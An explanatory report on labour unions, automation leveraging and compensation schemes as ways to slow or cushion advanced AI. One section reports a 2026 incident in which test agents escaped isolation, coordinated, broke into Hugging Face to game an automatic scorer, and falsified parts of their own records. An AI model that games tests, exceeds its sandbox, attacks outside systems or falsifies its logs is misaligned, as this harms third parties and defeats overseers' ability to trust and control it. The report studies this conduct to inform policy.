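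A ban on advanced AI would be much easier to ask for than to maintain. It would have to survive elections and years in which each new generation of chips made the forbidden research cheaper and more tempting. Staff at AI companies probably could not sustain the ban by themselves, particularly since many of them would lose their jobs if it worked.

### Whether workers would unite across borders

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne replied to Sterri and Skjelbred in the same journal. They quote a sentence that is not in the published version of *Automation and its Discontents*, so they seem to have answered an earlier draft. Most of their objections still apply, though.

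Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field. It seems to produce delays instead. The Swing rioters, for example, kept threshing machines off some English farms for years but did not stop anyone from designing better ones. The closest thing to a success that Cappelen and colleagues cite is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law they attribute to worries about automation. This example is doubtful, because the law's stated purpose is fire safety, and petrol station owners had lobbied for it to stop a cheaper self-service rival. The law also restricts only deployment, and only in one American state.

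The reply's most damaging objection is that unrest mainly puts pressure on the government of the country where it happens. Angry workers in the US have little influence over Chinese policy. A country that refused to join the ban could expect faster growth than its rivals, so every government would have a reason to stay out. Sterri and Skjelbred expect labour movements to coordinate internationally if unemployment rises everywhere, or if workers in countries where it rises more slowly see it coming. That is conceivable in Europe but hard to imagine in China, where the only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party. Chinese leaders fear unrest, so they might restrain AI at home to avoid it, but they could do that by protecting jobs without restricting AI research.

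Workers may also lose power as they lose work. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, has warned that AI could dilute human political power as it takes over jobs (Fortune, 2026). A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can already do their work, they can still vote and march, but they have lost their best means of pressure just when they are angriest. On this view, a labour movement should act while AI threatens jobs but has not yet taken many. Sterri and Skjelbred partly allow for this, saying that rational expectations of automation could also mobilise people.

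### Whether job loss would come in time

An AI company can train a dangerous model in months, while employers may need years to reorganise around a safe one. Sterri and Skjelbred raise this objection and reply that training is enormously expensive, and investors will fund it only if earlier models make money. So AI products have to spread through the economy, and take jobs, before anyone can afford to build a model that threatens humanity.

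The reply shows that AI companies need customers or confident investors, but not that they need mass unemployment. A company can earn a lot from people who use its models and keep their jobs, and investors often fund years of losses in the hope of a monopoly.

Sterri and Skjelbred's evidence that adoption lags behind ability counts against them, because a wide gap between what models can do and what employers do with them would make the backlash come late. To show the gap, they mention that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. They use this gap to argue that campaigners can safely let automation speed up.

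Companies can also use a model themselves before they sell it. The July letter opened with a warning that leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, models could improve very quickly inside a few laboratories while most office workers still have their jobs.

In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, thinks total unemployment and human extinction will probably arrive together, because both follow from building AI that can do everything better than people can. This helps campaigners who want workers to care about extinction, since they can present both dangers as one problem. But if the two come at about the same time, workers will have no time to organise between them, and the plan would have to rely on the smaller job losses that come earlier.

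### Whether workers would turn on research

Sterri and Skjelbred expect workers to demand a freeze on AI at a level where it can't threaten any more jobs. The freeze would also protect humanity from more dangerous systems, even if the workers weren't worried about those systems. But a ban on future models wouldn't help a translator who has already lost her work to an existing one. She would benefit more from limits on how employers use current models, or from compensation.

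Union leaders in the US have mostly asked for a say in how AI is introduced rather than a ban. In April 2026 the heads of many of the largest unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs", but they wanted an equitable rollout with workers in control, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026). The teachers' union AFT gave their main message as "AI is here". Sanders himself wanted a moratorium on new data centres, but building unions want the construction work. Two months later Chrissy Lynch, who heads the Massachusetts branch of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, was among the leaders who rejected a moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026).

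Wilkins's *Injury to One* describes Sanders's demand as a pause on AI development until workers have ample safety nets. If so, Sanders's supporters would have to stop campaigning once those safety nets were in place. Sterri and Skjelbred fear that safety nets would prevent a movement from forming, but under Sanders's condition, safety nets would end even a movement that had already succeeded.

Campaigners could try to change what workers want by changing what they think is at stake. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the blogger jesswhittles suggests treating job loss as a loss of human power, and asks whether people should keep certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure for humanity's sake. This framing might win support for stronger laws, but a law reserving such jobs for people would limit only the deployment of AI, not its development.

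### What happens if workers win only a deployment ban

Sterri and Skjelbred think a ban on deployment alone could be worse than no ban. If governments forbade employers to use advanced AI but let companies keep developing it, patient investors would fund the research while lobbying to overturn the ban. Each new model would be more profitable to use than the last, so the ban would become harder to defend every year. When governments eventually lifted it, employers would adopt several generations of progress at once.

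That sudden change would be dangerous because nobody would have tested the new systems gradually in the real world and found their faults while they were still small. Job losses that might have been spread over a decade would also come within a year or two, perhaps causing extreme unrest.

This argument conflicts with their reply about timing. In that reply, investors stop paying unless products reach the market and make money, but in this argument they pay for years of research that nobody may use. If investors are impatient, a deployment ban might be a good way to slow development because it would cut off its funding. If they are patient, dangerous models could arrive long before mass unemployment.

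The two claims might both hold if the ban were weak. Investors would keep funding AI if they expected the ban to end soon, or if it covered only a few countries or exempted the armed forces. So the warning applies best to a narrow or temporary ban, which is also the kind that workers in a single country are most likely to win. A broad and credible ban would frighten investors more, but existing models would remain, and governments might want those for war.

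Sterri and Skjelbred count a sharp rise in unemployment as a danger when it follows a failed ban, but their own plan needs a sharp rise to unite workers. Their real objection may be to the timing, because after a failed ban the shock comes when the dangerous models already exist.

### Harm, unrest and secrecy

Sterri and Skjelbred concede that their strategy is at least "ethically dubious", but they defend it as more acceptable than letting people suffer accidents in order to frighten the public, which they place closer to terrorism. They argue that most people think a firm may replace workers with machines if it gives them proper notice, because automation makes almost everyone richer in the long run, and that letting accidents happen has no such justification.

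An employer who automates a warehouse can defend the job losses by saying that cheaper goods will eventually benefit everyone, including the workers' children. Campaigners can't justify the harm this way, because they want to stop the technology before most of those benefits arrive. A campaigner who merely failed to prevent job losses would be easier to defend than one who opposed unemployment benefits to keep people angry.

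In their reply, Cappelen and his co-authors deny that accident leveraging involves causing accidents or, in any morally important sense, allowing them. They want people to prepare to use the accidents that happen anyway. This fits most of their original paper, but it is harder to reconcile with their remark about preferring liability to licensing, because they say liability rules are less likely to prevent accidents.

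Mass unemployment could also make other disasters more likely. Sterri and Skjelbred list three ways:

- Skilled people with no work and a grievance might use AI to commit atrocities.
- Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less willing to cooperate on a ban.
- Instability and tension between states could raise the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

The turn to authoritarian leaders would undermine the plan, which depends on governments trusting one another enough to sign a treaty and allow inspections. Futurism has reported similar fears of serious unrest, though it called mass AI unemployment "a major 'if'".

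Sterri and Skjelbred answer that preventing rapid automation probably isn't feasible, because it is hard to build a coalition before workers feel threatened. They may be right, but campaigners who are too weak to slow automation are probably also too weak to speed it up. The paradox would then matter mainly when campaigners decide whether to support benefits or an automation tax that others have proposed.

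Cappelen and his co-authors point out a problem with waiting that the published paper doesn't resolve. The more deeply employers build AI into their work, the harder it is to remove. A hospital that has relied on AI for five years may no longer have the staff to run without it. Faster automation would create more opponents of AI but also more people who depend on it. They say they don't know which effect is larger.

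The plan might also fail if people learned of it. Workers are unlikely to follow people who did nothing to save their jobs, and even less likely to follow people who helped eliminate those jobs. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some members of the AI safety community push automation forward while others build the coalition against it. They leave open whether anyone could coordinate this without the public finding out. Publishing the idea in a journal has made secrecy difficult, and any safety campaigner who now opposes a payment to displaced workers can expect questions about motive.

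### Accidents and job losses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, giving the kind of serious warning that Sterri and Skjelbred had feared would not come. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible and were looking for a way to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

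One of the models was internal, so no employer could buy it. Its dangerous behaviour therefore appeared before any customer's employee had lost a job to it, which is the worst order of events for automation leveraging.

The break-in was a mixed warning by the standards of Cappelen and his co-authors. AI had clearly caused it. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stressed that no human was in the loop and that the harm was real. But it killed nobody, and people could easily describe it as a badly configured test. An OpenAI employee whom Saunders quotes in *AIPolitics 25* contradicted that description, saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

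Size alone can't explain why people noticed the July break-in. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier incidents that drew little response, including one in which a hacker used AI to attack nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. That attack did far more tangible damage than the break-in, but a person was directing it. The essay suggests that the break-in got attention partly because the AI companies themselves said it was important. If so, accident leveraging depends on the companies it is meant to restrain being candid.

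By 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the hack, members of the House had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The bill had backers in both parties and would make leading companies build a shutdown switch (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, argued in September that AI companies should pay for the damage their systems cause, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would help China.

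None of these proposals would ban research. In *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), even Public Citizen, which later joined Irreplaceable's call for a freeze, responded to the break-in by asking for an investigation and stronger federal oversight. Hawley's liability rule is close to what Cappelen and his co-authors recommend to people who want to use accidents. But they had also advised campaigners to blame the whole industry, and most of the anger was directed at OpenAI.

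Other companies apparently saw the accident as a reason to build more AI rather than stop. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for security. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the alliance mostly a lobbying effort to present open models as safe while regulators considered limiting them.

Still, the break-in affected the debate about AI development more than job losses did. It was one of the two things that changed Amodei's mind about the pace of development. It may also have encouraged the staff letter two weeks later, although Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the letter to a summer of unsettling leaps in capability. Job loss produced no comparable event in 2026, and union leaders who feared it talked mainly about how employers should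 use AI. That doesn't refute Sterri and Skjelbred, whose argument concerns unemployment rising much faster than anyone has yet seen.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks accidents may soon stop providing clear warnings. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she describes agents that were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Some nevertheless learned to falsify parts of their own records, and METR found such falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Later agents could use the same skills against human investigators. Unemployment would be much harder to conceal, because the people who lost their jobs would know.

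## Union bargaining and strikes over AI

Most union leaders want a say in how employers use AI and a share of the money it makes, but few want to stop it. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), whose members include journalists, call-centre staff and some Google employees, described its goal as "not to stop new technologies" but to spread their benefits, according to New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* (2024). The New Labor Forum article *How the U.S. Labor Movement Is Confronting AI* reported that Liz Shuler, who heads the AFL-CIO, has asked employers to "bring workers in early".

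Union leaders have practical reasons for this position. Some of their members like the tools. Labor Notes' *Four Union Strategies to Fight on A.I* describes a conference where many teachers hated having AI in the classroom, while others thought it could take over tedious parts of the job. Both groups agreed that managers should never make them use it. Leaders also worry that employers will portray them as enemies of progress.

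Some of the dissent has come from actors and nurses. When SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, settled its 2023 strike, some members urged a vote against the deal, and some critics thought the union should oppose AI outright. National Nurses United later joined Irreplaceable's call for a freeze on AI development. But a hospital can't grant a freeze, so even a union that wants one has to bargain for something smaller.

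### How a contract restrains AI

A US employer whose staff have a union must negotiate with it over pay, hours and working conditions. But the employer doesn't have to negotiate over every business decision, and many contracts let management choose the equipment. Unions therefore try to write rules about technology into the contract.

The weakest rule is advance notice. Las Vegas hotels must tell the Culinary Union about new technology six months before introducing it, according to NOTUS's *Labor Unions Can’t Keep Up With AI*. Notice doesn't block the technology, but it gives the union time to find out what a tool does and prepare its demands.

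A duty to bargain is stronger than a duty to discuss because it obliges a company to negotiate in good faith, though not to agree. A company that only has to discuss new technology can listen and then carry on. The Financial Times wanted its journalists' union to have only a right to discuss new technology, but the journalists held out for a right to bargain over its effects.

Consent clauses let each worker decide whether to be copied. They suit actors because the employer wants to copy a particular face or voice. They would do little for a warehouse worker, since an employer can buy a robot without copying anybody.

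Staffing minimums reduce an employer's financial incentive to automate. If a port must employ one operator for each crane, it saves little by buying cranes that can partly steer themselves. A limit on replacement is more direct because it forbids the employer from giving certain work to machines.

The threat of a strike is behind all these rules. Most US union contracts forbid strikes until the contract expires, so a union's best chance to win new rules comes once every few years, and AI can change a lot in that time. The Culinary Union has a clause that reopens negotiations when AI enhances a tool already in use. Ted Pappageorge, its secretary-treasurer, told NOTUS that the union could then bargain again over notice, training and severance.

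AI may also make strikes less effective. When graduate students at Boston University went on strike in 2024, a dean suggested that professors use ChatGPT to give feedback or run discussions. The university backed down after an outcry, and the software was then a poor substitute for a teaching assistant. Better software would be a more serious threat to strikes. Performers' unions now bargain over what employers may do with members' digital copies during a strike.

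### Four contract fights

| Workers | Strike | Current contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| Film and television writers | 148 days in 2023 | May 2030 |
| Film and television actors | 118 days in 2023 | June 2030 |
| Video game performers | Almost a year, 2024–25 | October 2028 |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers | Three days in October 2024 | September 2030 |

The shortest of these strikes led to the strictest rules. A port closure costs the port's customers money within days, whereas a studio can keep earning money for months from films it has already made.

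### Writers and actors

In 2023, screenwriters feared that studios would generate a script with AI and then pay a writer a smaller fee to improve it. Their contract removes most of that saving. AI output doesn't count as "literary material", and a studio that gives a writer an AI draft can't reduce the writer's pay or credit because of it. Studios also can't make writers use AI, but they can still use AI drafts and make fewer programmes.

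Actors won the right to refuse a "digital replica", a computer-generated copy of their voice or likeness. If they consented, the studio had to pay them roughly what they would have earned on set. The rules had exceptions for satire, parody and comment, and studios could alter a performance without new consent if they kept to how the actor's work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". A studio could therefore change the script after filming and claim to be following it.

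The 2026 actors' contract closes that loophole, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). "Scripted" now refers only to a script the performer received by the last day of performing the scene. For films and programmes that start shooting from July 2027, studios will also need consent to dub a performance into another language with a replica. Studios can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused the work.

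The union found it harder to restrict wholly invented performers, such as the computer-generated "actress" Tilly Norwood. Many people expected it to demand a "Tilly Tax", under which a studio would pay into a union fund what a human would have earned in the role. The studios refused because they had not yet used such performers and dislike making rules for technology without a precedent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

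The union and the studios agreed instead to "a principle strongly favoring human performances". A studio that wants to put a synthetic performer in a human role must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The union can take a violation to an arbitrator, who may award more than a human would have earned.

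The two sides did not define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects each case to take about a month and thinks the delay and the uncertain result will deter studios. The first few rulings may remove that uncertainty. If an arbitrator accepts a modest improvement as "significant", other studios will know how little they have to prove. The definition of a synthetic also excludes characters voiced by a human, so a studio might avoid these rules by hiring one voice actor.

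Chuck Slavin, a background actor, complained that SAG-AFTRA's new contract "normalizes the use of AI replicas and synthetic performers", the Miami Herald reported. But over 91% of the members who voted approved it, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

The writers' and actors' 2026 contracts also cover the licensing of members' work for AI training. If a company licenses that work to train a commercial AI system, it must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, including any payment. The actors' clause applies only when an unaffiliated company pays for the licence, so it wouldn't cover a studio that trained its own model. Members might earn some money under these clauses, but neither clause gives the union a veto that would keep their work out of a model.

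The writers' union, the WGA, had other priorities in 2026. It described its health fund as a key focus of the talks and won $280 million in new contributions from the companies. It kept its 2023 protections against AI and added the clause on training. Fortune (2026) reported that the two sides reached a deal after about three weeks. The contract lasts four years instead of the usual three, so the writers will have to wait until 2030 for stronger rules unless the studios agree to reopen it.

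### Video game performers

Voice and motion-capture performers went on strike in July 2024, after more than 18 months of talks. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, blamed the large game companies for offering "loophole-filled language" on AI. During the strike it signed separate agreements covering 80 games, which helped it argue that other employers could afford its terms. Members approved a new contract with the large companies in July 2025, and one of the union's negotiators told Reuters that AI had been "the centerpiece of our proposal package", according to TRT World.

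*Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, an account of the contract by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains how performers consent to the use of replicas. The company must describe the planned use in reasonably specific terms, in a separate document or a rider that the performer signs. For most uses, it can't demand consent for future games when it first hires a performer. It pays for a cloned voice by the line, defined as about ten words. Within 90 days of the game's release, it must report how it used replicas.

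The contract also covers characters that generate new dialogue in a cloned voice during play. GamesBeat reported that companies must pay at least 7.5 times the ordinary minimum rate for this. This could still be cheap for a company if the character talks to millions of players for years.

Video game performers can suspend consent during a strike, so companies can't use their digital replicas to generate new material. But they can't withdraw a voice that a company has already built into a game for live conversation, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech*. As more games include such voices, a strike will interrupt less. Ordinary animation software and sound processing need no special consent, so most of the industry's existing automation can continue.

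### Dockworkers

The dockworkers' contract comes closer to a ban. The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) closed container ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024. Fortune (2025) put the number of strikers at 45,000, though Labor Notes gave 20,000. They went back to work after the employers offered a 62% raise over six years, but the two sides had not settled the issue of automation. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side. The two sides reached a deal in January, a week before a second strike could have begun, and nearly 99% of voting union members approved it, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025).

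The contract, which the employers' alliance USMX has published, sets blunter rules than any in the Hollywood contracts. It prohibits fully automated terminals and cargo-handling equipment, defined as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. It also bars "automation or artificial intelligence or quantum computing" from clerical work.

An employer that wants to introduce less complete automation must follow a timetable:

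1. It notifies the union in writing before it buys the equipment, and they have 120 days to negotiate at the port.
2. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to resolve the dispute.
3. If the committee fails, the dispute goes to arbitration within another 30 days.
4. The arbitrator rules within 30 days of the end of the arbitration.

The whole process could take about seven months, plus time for the hearing. The union can therefore delay a new machine but can't veto it, and the arbitrator may set the terms. An employer that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into a fund for the workers. If it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work. A large terminal could probably afford the fine more easily than the stoppage.

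The contract also sets staffing for the large cranes that stack containers in the yard. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that at a semi-automated terminal in Bayonne, New Jersey, these cranes move part of the way by themselves, and one worker watching a video feed can handle several at a time. Terminals must now have at least one operator for each new yard crane whenever they are serving ships and lorries at the same time. This removes much of the saving on labour from new cranes, but those already in use keep their present staffing. Before the contract text was public, Labor Notes had reported a broader promise of one extra job per semi-automated crane, including existing ones.

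Semi-automation will probably keep spreading, since the Port of Virginia planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had. The employers and the union have also promised to adopt technology that helps crane operators work faster, so the contract encourages some kinds of automation as long as a person stays at the controls.

### Labor Notes' four strategies

Labor Notes, a magazine and training organisation for union activists, calls AI a "management power grab". It recommends four strategies that have worked against earlier technologies: name the real problem, unionise it, ransom it and block it.

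Workers name the problem by finding out which tools their managers plan to use and which of these threaten their jobs or the quality of their work. National Nurses United has done this in its principles for "A.I. justice", which single out threats such as an algorithm that decides how many nurses work a shift or which tests a patient needs. A hospital can respond to an objection to one program much more easily than to a complaint about AI in general. Patients also have a reason to care who chooses their tests.

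The nurses' union argues that computers can't replace human expertise, and Labor Notes says much the same about AI in most jobs. This argument is risky for a union to depend on, because it weakens each time the technology improves. A demand that a nurse be responsible for the decision would still apply if the algorithm got better.

A union can unionise a technology by having its members take over the work it creates. When contractors rebuilt part of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, they planned to give the work on new welding machines to non-union staff, because the local union had no welders with the right certificates. The union bought a machine and trained its members on it. A hospital union could insist that its members check AI summaries of patients' records. This approach protects union jobs but doesn't slow AI, and may speed up its adoption by giving the employer trained staff.

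Workers ransom a technology when they make the employer pay for permission to use it. In 1960 the West Coast dockworkers' union accepted shipping containers and new machinery in exchange for better pay, pensions and a guarantee that employers would pay a set number of workers at each port, even if they needed fewer. But only the most senior of three groups of workers got the guarantee. These workers had little reason to worry when employers hired fewer people, and the union did not follow the work to the inland warehouses where people now unpacked the containers.

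Construction workers could also demand concessions, because AI companies can't build data centres without them. Labor Notes suggests that their unions should refuse to work on the projects that face the most local opposition, or demand money for public services. Refusing could slow construction, but most building unions would rather have the jobs.

Workers try to block a technology by forbidding particular uses of it. In a recent strike, about 15,000 New York nurses won contract language against some kinds of AI misuse. Oil refinery workers have tried to stop employers from using AI to track their movements and discipline them automatically. Such rules restrict AI only in the workplaces they cover. Even there, a refinery that can't use AI for discipline may still use it to run the plant with fewer people.

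### Unions inside AI companies

AI company staff are the workers best placed to slow development by striking. Some safety advocates have proposed a union for them, which could demand more cautious research and organise stoppages if the companies refused.

AI workers would have leverage because few people know how to train a frontier model, and a company couldn't replace hundreds of them within a few weeks. A union with members at several companies could also ask all of those companies to slow down together, which would reduce each company's fear of being overtaken. Hollywood unions already negotiate with the major studios as a group. An AI union could also protect employees who report dangers.

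Several things could take this leverage away. Staff receive much of their pay in shares, so a strike that hurt the company would also reduce their own wealth. If only one company's staff went on strike, its rivals could overtake it or hire the strikers, and the research would continue elsewhere. And if Amodei is right that AI already contributes heavily to building its successors, each new model may make a strike by researchers less disruptive.

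Labour law gives unions limited help in slowing AI development. US employers generally needn't negotiate over what products they make, and managers have no legal right to unionise. In Britain, a union that wins recognition through the legal process normally gains the right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. A lawful strike there must mainly concern matters such as jobs or working conditions. A union might get round these limits by asking for a right to refuse dangerous projects. Even if several companies agreed to its demands, competition law might prevent them from jointly limiting what they produce.

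The staff also might not ask for caution. They might want bigger bonuses and more computing power, or lobby against safety laws that threatened their jobs. Supporters reply that staff don't need to be more cautious than their managers, because having to bargain would itself make a company act more carefully. Bargaining may well slow some decisions, but a union could just as easily use its power to win a larger share of the profits from developing AI quickly.

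Google DeepMind's London staff have made the most serious attempt so far at union bargaining over AI. In May 2026 they asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition would cover about 1,000 people, Fortune (2026) reported. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reported that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind supported the move in a vote. Employees as a whole had not voted, so it is unclear how many of their colleagues agreed.

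Google refused later that month but offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*. The staff wanted Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, and to restore an abandoned promise not to make AI weapons or surveillance tools. These demands concern deployment, so Google could accept all of them without slowing the training of its next model.

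The staff letter of July 2026 came closer to the idea of a union for slower development, because its signatories worked for rival companies. But employees give up much less by signing a letter than by striking, and the signatories made their request to the government, whereas a union would have to ask employers to slow down.

### How many workers unions can protect

Few American workers have a contract that could restrain AI. In 2024, 6% of private-sector workers belonged to a union, according to the Center for American Progress (2025). Among all workers, including government employees, the figure is about 10%. Film studios, ports and Las Vegas hotels are unusual in having strong unions. Unions are weak in finance and software, where much of the work is already done on computers, so AI could take it over without new machinery.

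Even union members may lose work gradually. The United Food and Commercial Workers had 12,800 members at Kroger supermarkets around Dallas in 2018 and has 8,900 now, a fall of 30%. Bryan Wynn, the union's bargaining director, told NOTUS that Kroger uses AI to track shoppers and cuts staff hours to match. The figures don't show how much of the fall the software caused, because supermarkets have other reasons to cut staff. But they show why Wynn is bargaining over attrition, since a rule against dismissals wouldn't make an employer replace people who leave.

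Employers can also automate jobs that a union contract doesn't cover. In 2024 the delivery company UPS announced 12,000 job cuts, mainly among managers rather than union members, and its chief executive said AI had helped make them possible. UPS's union contract also doesn't stop the company from buying driverless vehicles.

Unions want laws that make organising easier. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a November 2026 brief from the Economic Policy Institute, recommends one such bill, the PRO Act, which has been before Congress for years. If it passed, more workers could bargain over AI, though most would probably do as existing unions do and try to influence how employers deploy it.

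### Whether unions slow new technology

Dockworkers on both American coasts have strong unions but made different deals. On the West Coast, an agreement let management introduce new technology without warning or consulting workers. California's ports were the first in the country to move cargo with driverless vehicles, which eliminated hundreds of jobs, according to Fortune (2024). The country's only fully autonomous cranes are on the West Coast. The East Coast had three semi-automated terminals in January 2025, according to Labor Notes.

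The ILA's refusal to accept full automation has very probably delayed it on the East Coast, though the contracts may not explain the whole difference. California's largest ports also handle enormous volumes of cargo and have little room to expand, which makes automation more attractive there.

Broader research doesn't show that workers' representatives usually have this effect. In *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), Belloc, Burdin and Landini compared more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. Representatives may help staff accept new machines, or higher labour costs may encourage employers to buy them. The study can't establish that representation caused the difference, because large modern factories are more likely to have both representatives and robots.

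To better isolate cause and effect, Bradley, Kim and Tian's *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017) compared US companies where a union narrowly won an election with companies where it narrowly lost, since such companies should otherwise be similar. Three years after a union victory, companies produced 8.7% fewer patents, and patent quality, measured by citations, was 12.5% lower. Possible reasons included lower research spending and the departure of productive inventors.

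That study measured invention rather than the use of robots or AI, so it is more relevant to a union at an AI company than to one at a port. It suggests that such a union might slow its employer's research without asking for a slowdown. But if the best researchers left for a rival, the industry might not slow nearly as much.

German unions and works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, more often influence the form that technology takes. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* describes German workers' rights over data protection and management decisions as among the strongest anywhere, and presents the phone company Deutsche Telekom as a case where both sides gained. German employers need the works council's agreement before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. A council can therefore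 delay a call-centre tool until the company promises not to use the tool's recordings to discipline anyone. Once it promises this, the company can install the tool in all its call centres.

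## Schemes to compensate displaced workers

A union that can't keep a machine out of a workplace may still be able to make the employer compensate the workers the machine replaces. Most American workers have no union, so politicians, researchers and some AI companies want the AI industry or the state to pay instead.

### The case for paying

The argument for compensation comes from an older debate about trade. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a country could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs and give the money to those who lost income. If the gains were larger than the losses, nobody would have to end up worse off. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) describes how the idea entered American politics. In 1954 the head of the steelworkers' union proposed aid for people who lost their jobs to imports, and the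 presidential commission he sat on rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the proposal as a senator and signed it into law as president, saying that people injured by foreign competition should not have to bear "the full brunt of the impact".

AI could divide gains and losses in the same way. If an insurance company replaces its claims staff with software, each customer may save a few dollars a year, while each clerk loses a salary. Kaldor's reasoning shows only that the winners could afford to pay the losers. Arguing that they should pay requires the moral premise that people who profit from a change shouldn't leave an unlucky few to bear its cost. Kennedy also had a practical reason to offer aid, since promising it helped him win the endorsement of organised labour.

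Some supporters of compensation also want to slow AI. Betz (2026) reported in *Employees at AI companies back Bernie Sanders bill cracking down on development* that Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who have each proposed taxing AI companies for the public's benefit, were pushing to halt the development of advanced AI. Others mainly want to make rapid change tolerable. Ramamurti writes in *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* that labour groups in Norway have supported automation in exchange for guarantees about retraining, new jobs or wages. Amodei, who partly shares both aims, wants to pace development for safety but expects fast growth to provide the taxes that would support displaced workers.

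Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls policies that buy time by restricting automation "brakes" and calls the safety net a "buffer". Most compensation schemes are buffers, though a tax on automation could be both.

### Who pays, and for what

| Scheme | Who pays | What triggers payment | How much and for how long | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severance in Las Vegas hotel contracts | The employer | A layoff caused by new technology | $2,000 per year of service, plus six months of health and pension benefits | In force |
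| Stronger unemployment insurance (2025 bill) | Employers, through payroll taxes, and the federal government | Losing a job for almost any reason except misconduct | 75% of earnings up to a state limit, for at least 26 weeks | Not enacted |
| Wage insurance for workers hurt by trade | The federal government | Taking a lower-paid job at age 50 or over | Half the gap in pay, up to $10,000 over two years | Lapsed in 2022 |
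| Retraining for workers hurt by trade | The federal government | Losing a job because of trade | About $13,600 of training on average, with extended unemployment benefits | Lapsed in 2022 |
| Automation tax (Casar's bill) | Large AI companies | Sales of AI, at a rate that rises with unemployment | 2% or 3% at first, spent on creating jobs | Not enacted |
| Public ownership stake (Sanders's bill) | AI companies, in shares | Nothing; everyone benefits | About $1,000 per person each year | Not enacted |

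Congress has not passed any of the 2025–26 bills. A worker who loses her job to AI today can claim ordinary unemployment benefits and whatever her employer or union contract provides.

### Severance in Las Vegas

The hotel contracts of 2023 are an unusually clear example of an employer paying for displacement. The Culinary Union (2023) announced that the contracts guaranteed advance notice of technology that would affect jobs, training for the new jobs it created, and health care and severance pay for anyone laid off because of it. The announcement gave no amounts, but the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *MGM workers cast 99 percent of votes for Culinary union contract* reported them, citing the union's Ted Pappageorge, as $2,000 for every year of seniority and six months of extra health and pension benefits, on top of six months' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily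 Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reported the same notice period at Caesars, also citing Pappageorge.

A worker with ten years' service would therefore receive $20,000. Pay and benefits together were due to reach the equivalent of $37 an hour by the end of the five-year contract, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wynn Staff Seals Union Pact, Strengthening Hold on Vegas Casinos*. At that rate, $20,000 equals about thirteen and a half weeks of full-time work, and the hotel would recover it from saved labour costs in the same time. A worker with one year's service would receive $2,000, or less than a week and a half of pay and benefits. The payment does not depend on whether or when the worker finds another job.

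A say in the choice of technology may be worth more to workers than compensation. Pappageorge said the union would take part in choosing prototypes and suppliers, so it can object while the hotel can still change its plans. The union has used the technology clauses "multiple times every month" since 2023, he said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. He didn't say how many of these cases ended in severance, which a hotel wouldn't owe if it cut jobs only by attrition.

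### Unemployment insurance

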